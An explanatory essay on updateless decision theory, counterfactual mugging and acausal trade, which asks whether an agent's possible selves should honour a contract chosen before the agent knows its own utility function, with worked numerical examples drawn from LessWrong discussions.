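# Contracts between an agent's possible selves when it does not yet know its utility function

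## What does it mean not to know your own utility function?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The textbook problem assumes that the agent knows its goals and is uncertain only about the outside world. A small body of work instead covers what an agent should do when it does not yet know what it will value. Most of this work is in posts and comments on LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the debate about unorthodox decision theories since 2009.

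One proposal is that the agent should choose a single plan for all its possible selves before it learns its utility function. Each possible self would then follow the plan, even when breaking it would better serve its own values. Such a plan is a timeless contract. The possible selves follow it because each would have chosen it before learning its values, even though they don't communicate and nobody enforces it.

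### Utility, prior and policy

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by some set of values. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. Take a farmer who must plant either wheat or rice and who thinks a dry summer more likely than a wet one. Her utilities and her prior are these:

| | Dry summer (70%) | Wet summer (30%) |
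|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 4 |
| Rice | 0 | 12 |

The expected utility of a choice is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Planting wheat has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and planting rice has 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so she plants wheat.

Now suppose a perfectly reliable forecast will arrive before planting. The farmer can choose a policy, a plan fixed in advance for what to do after each thing she might observe. With two forecasts and two crops, there are four policies. Planting wheat whatever the forecast is still worth 8.2, and planting rice whatever the forecast is still worth 3.6. Planting to suit the forecast is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, and planting against it is worth 1.2.

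The farmer can find the best policy in two ways. An updateful agent waits for the forecast, drops the possibility it rules out, and does what is best given what remains. An updateless agent works out which policy is best by its prior and follows it, even after learning which possibility is actual. Both methods give the farmer the same policy, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that they often agree.

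### Counterfactual mugging

The methods can recommend different actions when somebody else acts on a prediction of what the agent would do. The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You learn of the game only when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

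Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. The updateful agent therefore refuses, while the updateless agent pays. LessWrong's entry on updateless decision theory calls the updateful position dynamically inconsistent, because the agent would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss but refuses afterward. The entry attributes this inconsistency to both leading decision theories: causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for.

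Wei Dai set out the updateless alternative five months after Nesov's post, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and used the mugging as his first example. Dai pictures the agent as a procedure that the world runs like a subroutine. The world runs the procedure itself if the coin lands one way, and Omega's prediction of the procedure if it lands the other way. The procedure's answer to "pay or refuse?" determines the outcome in both branches, so the agent adds up the results in both, weighted by the prior. Evidence still matters, because a possible world that contains neither the agent in its present situation nor anything that depends on its answer adds the same amount to every option and drops out of the comparison.

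It matters that the agent picks a whole policy rather than one act at a time. In an example from LessWrong's entry, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, while the experimenter simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent that considers only its present choice may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same. An agent that compares policies will choose "$20 either way", which pays more than the other three policies.

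However, which policy is best depends on the agent's prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent is certain to meet one of the two, and meets No-mega with probability q, then paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Paying is better if q is below a threshold of just under a third. An agent is unlikely to meet either predictor, but the example shows how heavily an updateless agent relies on probabilities that it will never revise.

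Some philosophers reject the whole approach. The blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* considers a relative of the mugging in which a predictor puts $1,000 in one transparent box, and puts a million dollars in a second if it foresaw that you would take only the second. The post argues that taking both boxes is rational, since you can see the contents and taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. It grants that people who take one box mostly end up far richer. On this view, a profitable disposition can lead to an irrational act. I think this is the main disagreement between the two camps, and that more worked examples will not settle it, because both sides already agree on who gets the money.

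### Cooperation between exact copies

A contract needs at least two parties. The simplest two-party case is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, which Soares and Fallenstein work through. Both agents are deterministic, and each knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

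In causal decision theory, an agent treats the other agent's move as unaffected by its own. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for any p. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1. The argument for cooperating is that identical programs in identical situations give identical outputs, so only two of the four outcomes can occur, (2, 2) and (1, 1), and each agent prefers the first. This argument holds even if each agent cares only about its own payoff.

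Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists defend defection even against a perfect copy. They reply that causal decision theory gives conflicting advice about the same game. Under the theory, an agent that can rewrite its own code before the copying should become a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it should leave its code alone and defect, even though its preferences have not changed. Cooperation can also be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. Against an opponent that matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is better as long as the opponent matches the agent's move more than 75% of the time.

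Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other and rely on reasoning about each other's decisions. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for it and illustrated it with a game for twenty players. Any player may ask for a billion dollars, but the prize is paid only if exactly one player asks. Players who all reason alike cannot pick out a winner, so their best common policy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty. This gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins, whereas nobody wins if they all ask or if none do. Acausal trade does not require the agents to be alike, or even to be sure that the others exist. This makes it much harder, because each party must predict a stranger. Possible selves that grow out of one program largely avoid that problem, since they reason identically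 before they observe anything.

### Values not yet discovered and values not yet formed

So far the agent has known what it wants. We can model ignorance about values by relabeling the columns of the farmer's table from "dry" and "wet" to "she turns out to like bread" and "she turns out to like rice". The sums stay the same, and the best policy is again to wait, then grow what she likes.

Abram Demski uses this device in general form in *Geometric UDT*. He represents an agent that is unsure which of two utility functions it has as having a single function, which scores the outcome by one or the other depending on what the agent's values in fact are. Uncertainty about values then becomes another uncertainty about the world, which the prior can cover and a policy can respond to. The relabelled table tacitly assumes that its 10 and its 12 are on the same scale, but they now belong to different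 utility functions, and nothing so far has shown that the two functions share a scale.

The device also covers two different conditions. An agent may have values and not know what they are, or its values may not exist yet. Demski's own case is the first kind, a machine that starts out unsure what people value and learns by observing them. In the comments he distinguishes this uncertainty from a mixed preference. A woman who likes opera and football equally has nothing to find out about her values. But if she thinks she is equally likely to really love opera or really love football, a plan that serves only football may turn out to be a disaster for her. Another commenter doubts that people have hidden true values and suggests that they want to follow a good process for working out what to value. If that is right, much of what looks like undiscovered value is closer to value that does not exist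 yet.

In the other case, the agent's values do not exist yet. Chance may determine them, as when a designer tosses a coin to decide which of two utility functions to install in a program. Experience may also determine them. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls "personally transformative" experiences change a person's utility function, even if they teach her nothing new. Having a child is the familiar example. Standard decision theory has trouble here because its formula uses only one utility function, while a would-be parent has one now and may have another later.

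The expected-utility calculation is much the same in either condition, but the reasons for accepting a common plan may differ. Someone with undiscovered values could be agreeing to give up something she already cares about, while the program waiting for its coin toss has nothing of its own to give up. Paul's would-be parent is a third case, because her present values may conflict with her later ones.

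### Copies that exist and selves that never will

In some cases, all of an agent's possible selves exist. Skalse (2018) describes one in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, where two copies of a program with a goal like "gain resources" share an environment. Skalse defines a utility function as a function from world states to real numbers. The copies have different utility functions by this definition because each pushes the world towards states in which it holds the resources itself. Commenters attributed the difference to an implicit "I" in the goal. The goal does not assign numbers to world states until someone specifies which agent "I" refers to. One commenter argued that standing in different places is enough to give two copies different utility functions, and another replied that such copies might share a function and act on it differently.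 The second view seems right by Skalse's definition. The important point for a contract is that a copy that has not yet looked around does not know which utility function is its own. The commenter cousin_it proposed that a smart enough agent would adopt a weighted sum of all the copies' utilities at that point.

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms* (2017) has a notation that covers both Skalse's copies and the coin toss. It gives each of two agents a probability of existing, which need not be independent, and adds a probability that both exist. This joint probability is 1 for Skalse's copies and 0 for the two selves in the coin toss, because only one of them will ever exist.

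The difference affects what a contract can deliver. When copies cooperate, both can end up better off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When only one self exists, it may give something up under the contract while the benefit falls in a world that never comes about. Nesov deliberately built this feature into his problem. In a postscript, he stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a "many-worlds" universe, the reading of quantum physics on which every outcome happens somewhere. That removes one popular reason for paying. The forum contributor AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), later defended updateless choice partly by arguing that all outcomes of a random event really occur in parallel universes. A reader persuaded only by that argument has a reason to honour a contract with existing copies, but needs another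 reason to honour one with selves that never exist.

Armstrong also imagines "waiting souls", one for each utility function, who negotiate before the universe begins. He calls their position the Rawlsian veil of ignorance, after the political philosopher John Rawls. Someone behind the veil chooses without knowing which person, or here which possible self, they will be. They cannot set the terms to favour their own values because they do not know what those values are.

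Should an agent's possible selves follow a common policy that they would have chosen behind the veil, whether they coexist or only one of them ever exists? If so, which of their values would that policy serve?

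## Why would an agent agree to serve values it may not end up with?

A short argument for such a contract lies behind the weighted sum of utilities that cousin_it proposed under Skalse's post about two resource-seeking copies. The program would rewrite itself at startup, and the weight on each copy's selfish utility would be the program's prior probability of being that copy. If the program gives probability pᵢ to being copy i, and copy i would otherwise have the utility function uᵢ, the program adopts

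U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The program makes the same expected-utility calculation as the farmer, except that it is uncertain which copy it will be rather than whether the summer will be dry. It wants resources for itself, so it looks after each copy in proportion to its chance of being that one, even if it has no sympathy for them. Another commenter pictured the copies as Alice and Bob, clones who fight over dollars because each wants them in a different wallet. If the original program thought it was equally likely to become either clone, it would value a dollar in either wallet equally and spend nothing on moving dollars between them.

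In an example from a forum discussion of selfishness, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The egoist is equally likely to become either copy, so it expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of pleasure if the chooser keeps and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives. Before the copying, it therefore wants the chooser to give, but a chooser who is still an egoist will keep. This gives the egoist a selfish reason to stop being an egoist before it is copied. The result depends on the prior, since an egoist with more than a two-thirds chance of becoming the chooser would prefer that the chooser keep.

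Wei Dai treats this as a general defect of values that refer to "me", which he calls indexical. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that such values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that examined them would want to replace them. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the problem by assumption. Its utility function scores whole worlds, and nothing in a description of a world marks any inhabitant as "me". The function may still give some copies more weight than others, as long as the weights don't change with what the agent observes. Dai doesn't count this as a solution, because humans seem to have indexical values. A person who sees nothing wrong with caring more about herself once she knows who she is may therefore be unmoved by an argument that would persuade an ideal program to adopt the weighted sum.

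### Why identical code makes agreement easier

Skalse replied that agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate whenever they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting, and agreed that adopting a shared utility function might enforce it with very little loss. But this reasoning doesn't depend on shared code, so if it works, it should work for very intelligent agents of any origin, and we should rarely find two of them with different utility functions. Skalse apparently meant this to suggest that the argument proves too much.

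cousin_it answered that a deal between programs with identical code "barely feels like trade at all", since they reason identically at the start. Trade between programs with different code was much harder, and in 2018 cousin_it thought that nobody could yet formalise it.

The comments under *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post that tries to make acausal trade look ordinary, explain why it is hard to trade this way with strangers. Suppose you believe that somebody in an unreachable place will do you a favour if you do one for them. You have a reason to do yours only if their prediction of you depends on what you really do, because otherwise your choice doesn't affect whether you get theirs. You also have to pick a partner from more candidates than there are atoms in the visible universe, and for each one who would reward an act, another may want the opposite. The post notes that an agent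 automatically has a good model of its partner when the partner is a copy. Humans are somewhere in between. As LessWrong's entry on acausal trade points out, we know that other people exist with goals, constraints and minds much like our own, even if we can't name them.

Symmetry also helps with the mathematics. *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, concedes that updateless theorists only have any idea how to solve very symmetric games. The game between copies that have observed nothing is as symmetric as possible.

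Theorists have since made some progress on agents that run different programs. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation face a regress, because A must simulate B simulating A. According to *Acausal normalcy*, they can avoid the regress by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other. It cites a 2019 paper that uses constructions like Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. It also cites a simpler method from 2023. cousin_it's remark is therefore too pessimistic now. But a proof about another agent requires an accurate description of that agent, and strangers who can't communicate don't have one. The best answer to Skalse is therefore that the argument for merging goals extends beyond copies, but only to the extent that the agents can know how each other reasons.

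Chris van Merwijk raised three practical objections. An agent may be unable to change its own code until it has observed something, for instance if it has to reprogram itself through an external device. It may not know that it has copies. Its architecture may also make the change difficult. He wrote that two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt a weighted average of their utility functions would have to alter their brains significantly, and he expected that most future AI systems would not be built to make such a change either. cousin_it replied that the claim was mostly about idealised updateless agents, not humans.

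The reply requires conceding a good deal, though more on some points than others. An ideal updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite itself in time, because it keeps to its policy after making observations. Nor does it need to know that it has copies, as long as it assigned some probability to having them. The point about architecture still holds, because the weighted sum describes what an agent would choose if it could choose its values freely at the start, and most minds we know of can't.

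### Lollipops and paperclips

Alice and Bob want the same kind of thing, but in a case from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the parties want different things and gain because each thing is easier to make in a different world. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P, the reverse is true. You want paperclips, and you are in world L. An agent that wants lollipops tells you that, before it knew which world this was, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-makers in world P, as long as they would give it all of theirs in world L. It now asks you for your resources. Ngo holds that updateless decision theory tells you to hand them over.

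The numbers in this example are invented and are not Ngo's. The two worlds are equally likely. Each world has a lollipop self and a paperclip self, each with one unit of resources. A unit makes 10 of whichever good is easier to make in that world, or 1 of the other. Each self can make its own good, or both can always make the easier one.

| | World L | World P | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipops, acting alone | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
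| Lollipops, under the contract | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Paperclips, acting alone | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Paperclips, under the contract | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Each self gives up 1 of its good in one world and receives an extra 10 in the other, so each gains 4.5 on average. In Ngo's story, the selves know their values from the start and are unsure only which world they are in. A program that doesn't yet know which self it will become has an even easier choice, because the contract is better for it whatever its values turn out to be. Nothing so far has put lollipops and paperclips on a common scale, but the program can agree without deciding how many lollipops are worth a paperclip.

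The gain depends on uncertainty about which good is easier to make. Let q be the probability of world L. The lollipop self expects 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q lollipops if it acts alone and 20q under the contract, so it gains only if q is above 1/11. Likewise, the paperclip self gains only if q is below 10/11. Both therefore gain when q is between about 9% and 91%, even if one world is much more likely than the other. At q = 1, lollipops are certain to be easier to make, and the paperclip self would give up its only paperclip and get nothing in return.

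The selves must also care about both worlds. A paperclip self that finds itself in world L has a reason to give up its unit only if it still values the paperclips in world P. An updateful self no longer values them, so it will keep its unit.

If only one self exists, updatelessness alone isn't enough to justify the contract. Suppose that a second fair coin decides whether the program becomes a lollipop self or a paperclip self, and that this self is alone in its world with a single unit. There are now four equally likely cases. If lollipop values count lollipops in all four, acting alone yields an expected (10 + 1) / 4 = 2.75 lollipops, and making whichever good yields 10 per unit gives (10 + 10) / 4 = 5. Such values are nosy, meaning that they also count what happens in worlds where the agent has other values. *Geometric UDT* calls such utility functions "nosy neighbors". Local values count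 only what happens in worlds where they are the agent's actual values. By local lollipop values, acting alone is still worth 2.75, but the contract is worth only 10 / 4 = 2.5, because the lollipops that a paperclip self makes don't count. Possible selves with local values would therefore do better acting alone.

A commenter on Ngo's proposal objected that such an agent will lose its resources to any world in which it would have cared about something easy to achieve. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money from you by promising an enormous reward that you can't quite rule out. Ngo was content to give up resources in the lollipop case, but he thought it would be nuts to hand everything over to an agent that wanted to maximise pain just because pain was easier to produce than pleasure.

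Ngo didn't explain what separates the two cases, but we can work out a possible answer from the invented numbers. Lollipop-makers don't mind paperclips, but suppose each self disliked the other's good, and each unit of it lowered that self's utility by d. Acting alone is then worth 5.5 × (1 − d) to each self and the contract is worth 10 × (1 − d), so the gain is 4.5 × (1 − d). The gain shrinks as d grows and disappears at d = 1, where the two sets of values are exactly opposed. For example, someone who dislikes pain as much as she values pleasure would gain nothing from this contract with a pain-maximiser who dislikes pleasure as much as it values pain.

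The commenter still objected that an agent that maximises expected utility takes every deal that looks good by its prior, and that protecting it by ruling out extreme beliefs only moves the problem into the way it forms beliefs. He is right that the contract can be no better than the prior behind it. With q at one half, giving up a paperclip is an excellent deal for the paperclip self, but if its prior should have put q at 95%, it has made a bad deal.

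### A policy that takes values as an input

The lollipop case came up while Ngo was rethinking how an updateless agent should treat its own utility function. He started from a version of the theory in which the agent has present knowledge and beliefs Y and a utility function U. To make a decision, it goes back to an earlier state X, in which it knew less, and briefly searches for the policy P that would best serve U, given what it would expect from X. It then does what P prescribes for its present state, which Ngo writes as P(Y).

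Ngo found it suspicious that the rewound agent loses so much knowledge but keeps its utility function, U. If the agent no longer knows who or where it is, it is unclear how it could know what it cares about. He proposed withholding U as well and letting the rewound agent choose a policy P(Y, U), which prescribes an act for each combination of what the agent might come to know and what it might come to value.

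In the lollipop case, Y is either "this is world L" or "this is world P", and U is either the lollipop function or the paperclip function. A policy must fill in four entries:

| | Acting alone | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| World L, lollipop values | lollipops | lollipops |
| World L, paperclip values | paperclips | lollipops |
| World P, lollipop values | lollipops | paperclips |
| World P, paperclip values | paperclips | paperclips |

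A self looks only at U if it acts alone and only at Y if it keeps the contract. With two goods and four entries, there are 16 possible policies, and the rewound agent must pick one without knowing which utility function it will have. It therefore has to do well by all the utility functions it expects it might have. Ngo recognized that this means adding up the utilities of what are really different agents, and that there is no canonical way to do it.

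Ngo's first repair was to have the rewound agent choose a value-learning rule V along with the policy P. V takes what the agent knows and returns a utility function, in a form that can be compared with the other functions it might return. The agent would look for the pair of P and V for which P(Y) scores best according to V(Y), across the states of knowledge Y that it expects from X. Ngo withdrew this idea in an edit, saying only that it doesn't work. One clear flaw is that an agent that picks its own value-learning rule can pick one that makes its values easy to satisfy. The rule "value whatever is easy to get here" would score well in both worlds, and the rule "value things as they are" would give a perfect score without the agent doing any work.

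Ngo's replacement was to go back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, and an earlier state of knowledge. U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should change, and the agent picks P and V to satisfy U′. It can no longer cheat by choosing values that are easy to satisfy, unless it wanted to grow into such values. The earlier agent may instruct its later self to change its utility function. Ngo admitted that this sounds wacky, but asked whether it was any stranger than an instruction to change policy, given that you acquired your values by some process.

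U′ helps some of the agents from the previous section more than others. L. A. Paul's would-be parent has present values, which can include a view about what sort of parent she would like to become. For her, U′ determines how much each possible later self should count. But the program waiting for its coin toss has no earlier preferences, so the question of how to add up the utilities remains open. Where U′ exists, the contract is no longer quite a bargain among equals behind a veil, because the earlier self sets the terms to suit its own preferences.

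The commenter who had complained about muggings also doubted that there was anything new here. He argued that an updateless agent can treat the output of V as one more observation and then apply the ordinary theory. Ngo answered that nobody observes their utility function directly, so an agent needs some algorithm to get from its experiences to its values, and V supplies that algorithm. The commenter accepted this but said that once V is fixed, the rest is the old theory. He seems to be right on the formal point, because if V is fixed, then Y determines U, and P(Y, U) can do nothing that P(Y) couldn't. This is Demski's device of treating uncertainty about values as uncertainty about the world. Ngo's version adds something only when V has not yet been chosen, and the purpose of U′ is to choose it.

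Another reply explained why earlier work had left the question alone. The people who developed updateless decision theory assumed that an agent has one unchanging preference, separate from its knowledge, and they saw going back to an earlier state as a way to protect that preference. They usually left out the complication of an agent not knowing its own preference. Ngo accepted this history but thought it misleading to picture an agent as having its prior and its utility function from the beginning. He doubted that his variant was useful in itself, but it made updateless decision theory look to him more like an ethical theory and left him suspicious of the idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

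### The contract as a small agent

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, instead describes a contract as a small computation that several agents allow to guide some narrow part of their behaviour. They use their own values to choose a contract for its general character, then follow its outputs without checking each one first. He compares it to laws, social norms and moral principles, each of which governs a small part of what a person does and applies in the same way to many people.

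The program's small size matters because large agents can't simulate each other in detail, let alone each other's worlds. But they can all understand a simple program, and its output doesn't depend on who runs it or why. Nesov's example is that 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the sum. Because the agents all consult the same program, they can use it to settle in advance what each should do in each situation, and so coordinate without ever meeting.

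A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* adds that the contract may be an agent with its own values, which need not match those of anyone who signs it. In the lollipop case, the contract could want as many objects as possible, of either kind, even though neither self cares about the total for its own sake. It would tell both selves to produce whichever good is easier to make, and each would expect 10 instead of 5.5. The contract would only need to know which good that is. According to the same comment, a contract's instructions can also depend on who has signed, which gives each party some influence over it. For example, a contract could tell the lollipop self to make paperclips in world P only if the paperclip self has signed too.

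cousin_it's weighted sum is also a set of values that none of the copies started with, but cousin_it's agent takes it on as its entire utility function. Nesov's signatories keep their own values and hand over only some of their decisions. This goes some way towards meeting van Merwijk's point about architecture, since it is easier to follow a rule than to rebuild a mind around a new goal.

Nesov also offers a reason for a self to consider another self that doesn't exist. Suppose agent O knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, agent E knows that it is even, and agent U doesn't know which it is. A sane E can't exist if the digit is odd, so O has no direct reason to consider E's interests. But U must consider E, because for all U knows, E is the real one. O has reason to consider U, an ignorant version of itself, and through U it has reason to consider E. A program that doesn't yet know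 its values can take the place of U, with O as the self it becomes and E as the self it might have become. The argument is weakest in the step from O to U, because an updateful agent sees no reason to keep consulting a version of itself that knew less.

One sceptic asked how you could tell that some giant, messy agent elsewhere would follow the contract and not just let you waste your resources on it. You can't check on this partner along the way, as you could in ordinary dealings. Nesov replied that your part is to follow the contract, and that reasoning about who else will follow it is part of the contract itself. The contract is drawn up for whole classes of possible parties without using the facts of your own situation, as if behind a veil of ignorance. The sceptic found this too abstract. That objection is hard to dismiss when the other parties are strangers, because someone still has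 to estimate how many of them will comply.

Possible selves of one program can coordinate more easily than strangers can. The comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that choosing a policy updatelessly exploits coordination that already exists, but doesn't create it between agents that had never thought about each other. Strangers must find a common contract and sign it before they can benefit. The lollipop self and the paperclip self start out as one program with one policy, so they can skip both steps, and they stay coordinated as long as each keeps following that policy.

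## Does the contract bind a self that already knows its values?

A program has good reason to accept the contract before it learns whether it will want lollipops or paperclips. But a paperclip self that already knows it is in world L seems to have nothing to gain by keeping the contract. Armstrong argues in *Acausal trade: universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late* (2017) that an agent has no reason to honour a deal that could have appealed to it only before it existed.

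Armstrong argues against the kind of agreement that his "waiting souls" might reach before the universe begins. Its supporters think that every agent should follow a deal based on a prior over all the values that agents might have had, and should ignore the fact that it exists with the values it has. Armstrong thinks the case for this only superficially resembles the case for paying in counterfactual mugging, because an agent can profit by committing early to pay Omega, but an existing agent never profits from a deal with agents that don't exist.

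### When commitment pays

The argument starts from Newcomb's problem, the version of the two-box puzzle in which the second box is closed. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, so a predictor who foresees this leaves the second one empty. If the agent expects to play such games, it will rewrite itself to take only the second box, because it expects to end up richer when predictors who examine it after the change put a million dollars there. It will still take both boxes from a predictor who decided before the change, because it thinks it can't affect a past decision. An agent that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory, always takes only the second box, because it also counts the correlation between its choice and earlier predictions of it.

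An agent that hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss will commit to paying, since the commitment is worth $4,950 on average. If it first thinks about the game when Omega truthfully tells it that the coin landed tails, Armstrong grants that there may be arguments from symmetry or rationality for paying anyway, but no longer one from profit. The agent has been lucky, and he sees no reason for it to undo its luck.

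Armstrong then replaces "the coin landed tails" with "17 × 19 = 323". Most people need a moment to check this, and during that moment an agent could commit to paying Omega, just as it could before a coin toss. He thinks the agent should clearly do the multiplication instead. Once it has, it knows that the answer is 323 and that paying gains it nothing. The example would also work with a question about a favourite book, if answering took a little thought.

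The example is less clear than Armstrong suggests. If the agent thinks for a moment that the statement is as likely to be false as true, and Omega's prediction depends on what it decides in that moment, then committing is worth $4,950, the same as before a coin toss, while doing the sum and then refusing is worth nothing. An expected-utility calculation made in that moment therefore favours committing. Armstrong's verdict seems to rest instead on the intuition that nobody should decide what to do on the basis of a few seconds of ignorance. That intuition is reasonable, and it is awkward for updateless agents, which have to decide how much of their knowledge to set aside.

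In these examples, the agent's only failing is thinking about the game too late. Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to commit early if it can, but an agent can't commit before it exists, so he writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late." He imagines Omega telling you that you had an even chance of being born with a radically different and stupid set of values, V′, instead of your actual values, V. You have had V since you began to exist, so agreeing to serve V′ would never have been profitable for you.

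He adds that even if an ideal agent ought in some abstract sense to accept the deal, an agent that hadn't accepted it would never want to change its mind, because it would gain nothing. Humans aren't ideal agents, so he concludes that neither we nor the agents we create have to accept such deals.

### Exceptions

Armstrong allows that the deal can sometimes benefit you. Somebody might simulate both possible agents before either exists and let them negotiate. Your simulated version would gain from a deal because it doesn't know which agent will be born. The real you would gain nothing by keeping the deal, but if you can't tell whether you are the simulation, agreeing may be worthwhile.

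Suppose, for illustration, that you lose 1 unit of utility by keeping the deal if you are born, and gain 10 if the other agent is born and keeps its side. If each of you is equally likely to be born, a simulation expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 by agreeing, whereas the real you loses 1. If s is the probability that you are the simulation, agreeing is worth 4.5s − (1 − s), which is positive when s is above 2/11, or about 18%. This assumes that your values are nosy, because if they were local, you would gain nothing from the other agent's side of the deal.

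A large network of agents might also have committed to the agreement and to enforcing it. An agent would then profit from following the agreement in the ordinary way, so Armstrong doesn't regard this as a counterexample. Such a network doesn't help a timeless contract either, because a timeless contract by definition has no enforcer.

The remaining exception depends on modal realism, the view that every possible world exists. If worlds where you were never born are real, and you care about what happens in them, you have a reason to trade with their inhabitants. Armstrong classes this as ordinary acausal trade, because he sees no philosophical distinction between another world and a part of our own world that we can't affect. AlephNeil's appeal to parallel universes is also an exception of this kind, since it assumes the other self is real.

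### Selves that shared an earlier moment

The case against never-existence insurance works only if you had V from the start, but many possible selves didn't start out with their values. The copies in cousin_it's proposal ran as one program before either looked around, and that program had a selfish reason to adopt the weighted sum, like someone who hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss. A program can have such a reason even before it has any values, as in the lollipop case, where the contract is better for it whatever it turns out to want.

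Whether the two selves ever coexist doesn't matter here. Suppose a designer switches the program on and tosses the coin an hour later. Only one of the two selves will ever exist, but that self could have committed during the hour before it had its values. If the designer tosses the coin first and then switches on a program that already has its values, the program has no chance to commit before it has them.

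| Program | Was there an earlier moment? | Does it have a profit motive to join now? |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to the contract, then learned its values | Yes, and it used it | It doesn't need one, because it has already bound itself |
| Learned its values before it thought of the contract | Yes, but it missed it | No |
| Had its values when the designer switched it on | No | No |

Armstrong's point about non-existence applies only to the program in the bottom row. The program in the middle row is like someone who first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed. Van Merwijk's practical objection matters here, because an agent that can't change its own code in time will miss its chance however well it reasons. People are harder to place, because L. A. Paul's would-be parent can bind her later self in some ways, but nobody could make arrangements before acquiring the temperament they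 were born with.

### The updateless reply

An updateless agent doesn't need to have committed to the contract before learning its values, because it judges by its prior even if it first considers the contract afterward. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, defends this reasoning in a comment under Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). His example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a person stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. Soares says he would pay, but not because he had committed to it. When he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He considers it a misconception that theories that reason this way are about making commitments while you lack knowledge.

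Unlike the hitchhiker, the paperclip self in world L hasn't received a benefit in the world it lives in, but Soares extends the reasoning to this case too. He expects capable civilisations to give something up in return for help in branches of history where things went wrong for them, because they don't label one branch as the real one when comparing outcomes.

Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter under Matolcsi's post, cares only about the real world. He agrees that beforehand he is better off if the driver expects him to pay, but once he is at the cash machine he is better off keeping his money. He thinks people usually justify acting as if nonexistent worlds mattered by appealing to rules of rationality that link choices made at different times, and he sees no independent reason to accept such rules. Wei Dai found this puzzling. If you care only about the one real world, your later self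 knows more about which world that is and should be better placed to decide, but your earlier self would sometimes want to overrule it. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives because they know different things.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses two terms from economics. A strategy is ex post optimal if it actually leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would, and ex ante optimal if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when it chooses. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing to pay Omega is ex post optimal. Whether it is also ex ante optimal depends on when the agent counts as choosing. Armstrong takes this to be when Omega asks for the money, but an updateless agent evaluates the choice as if it were choosing before the toss, whether or not it existed then.

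They therefore differ on whether possibilities an agent has ruled out should still count in its decisions. Armstrong's remark about changing one's mind can't settle this, because each kind of agent is satisfied with its own way of deciding. He is right that an updateful agent that never joined would see no gain in joining, but an updateless agent that keeps the contract sees no gain in leaving, because it still judges by its prior.

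Serving V′ may require the further premise that an agent learned her own values by observation and could set them aside. In counterfactual mugging, the agent values dollars the same way however the coin lands, so someone could agree to keep counting the heads branch and still reject this premise. Ngo's proposal to withhold the utility function from the rewound agent amounts to accepting it.

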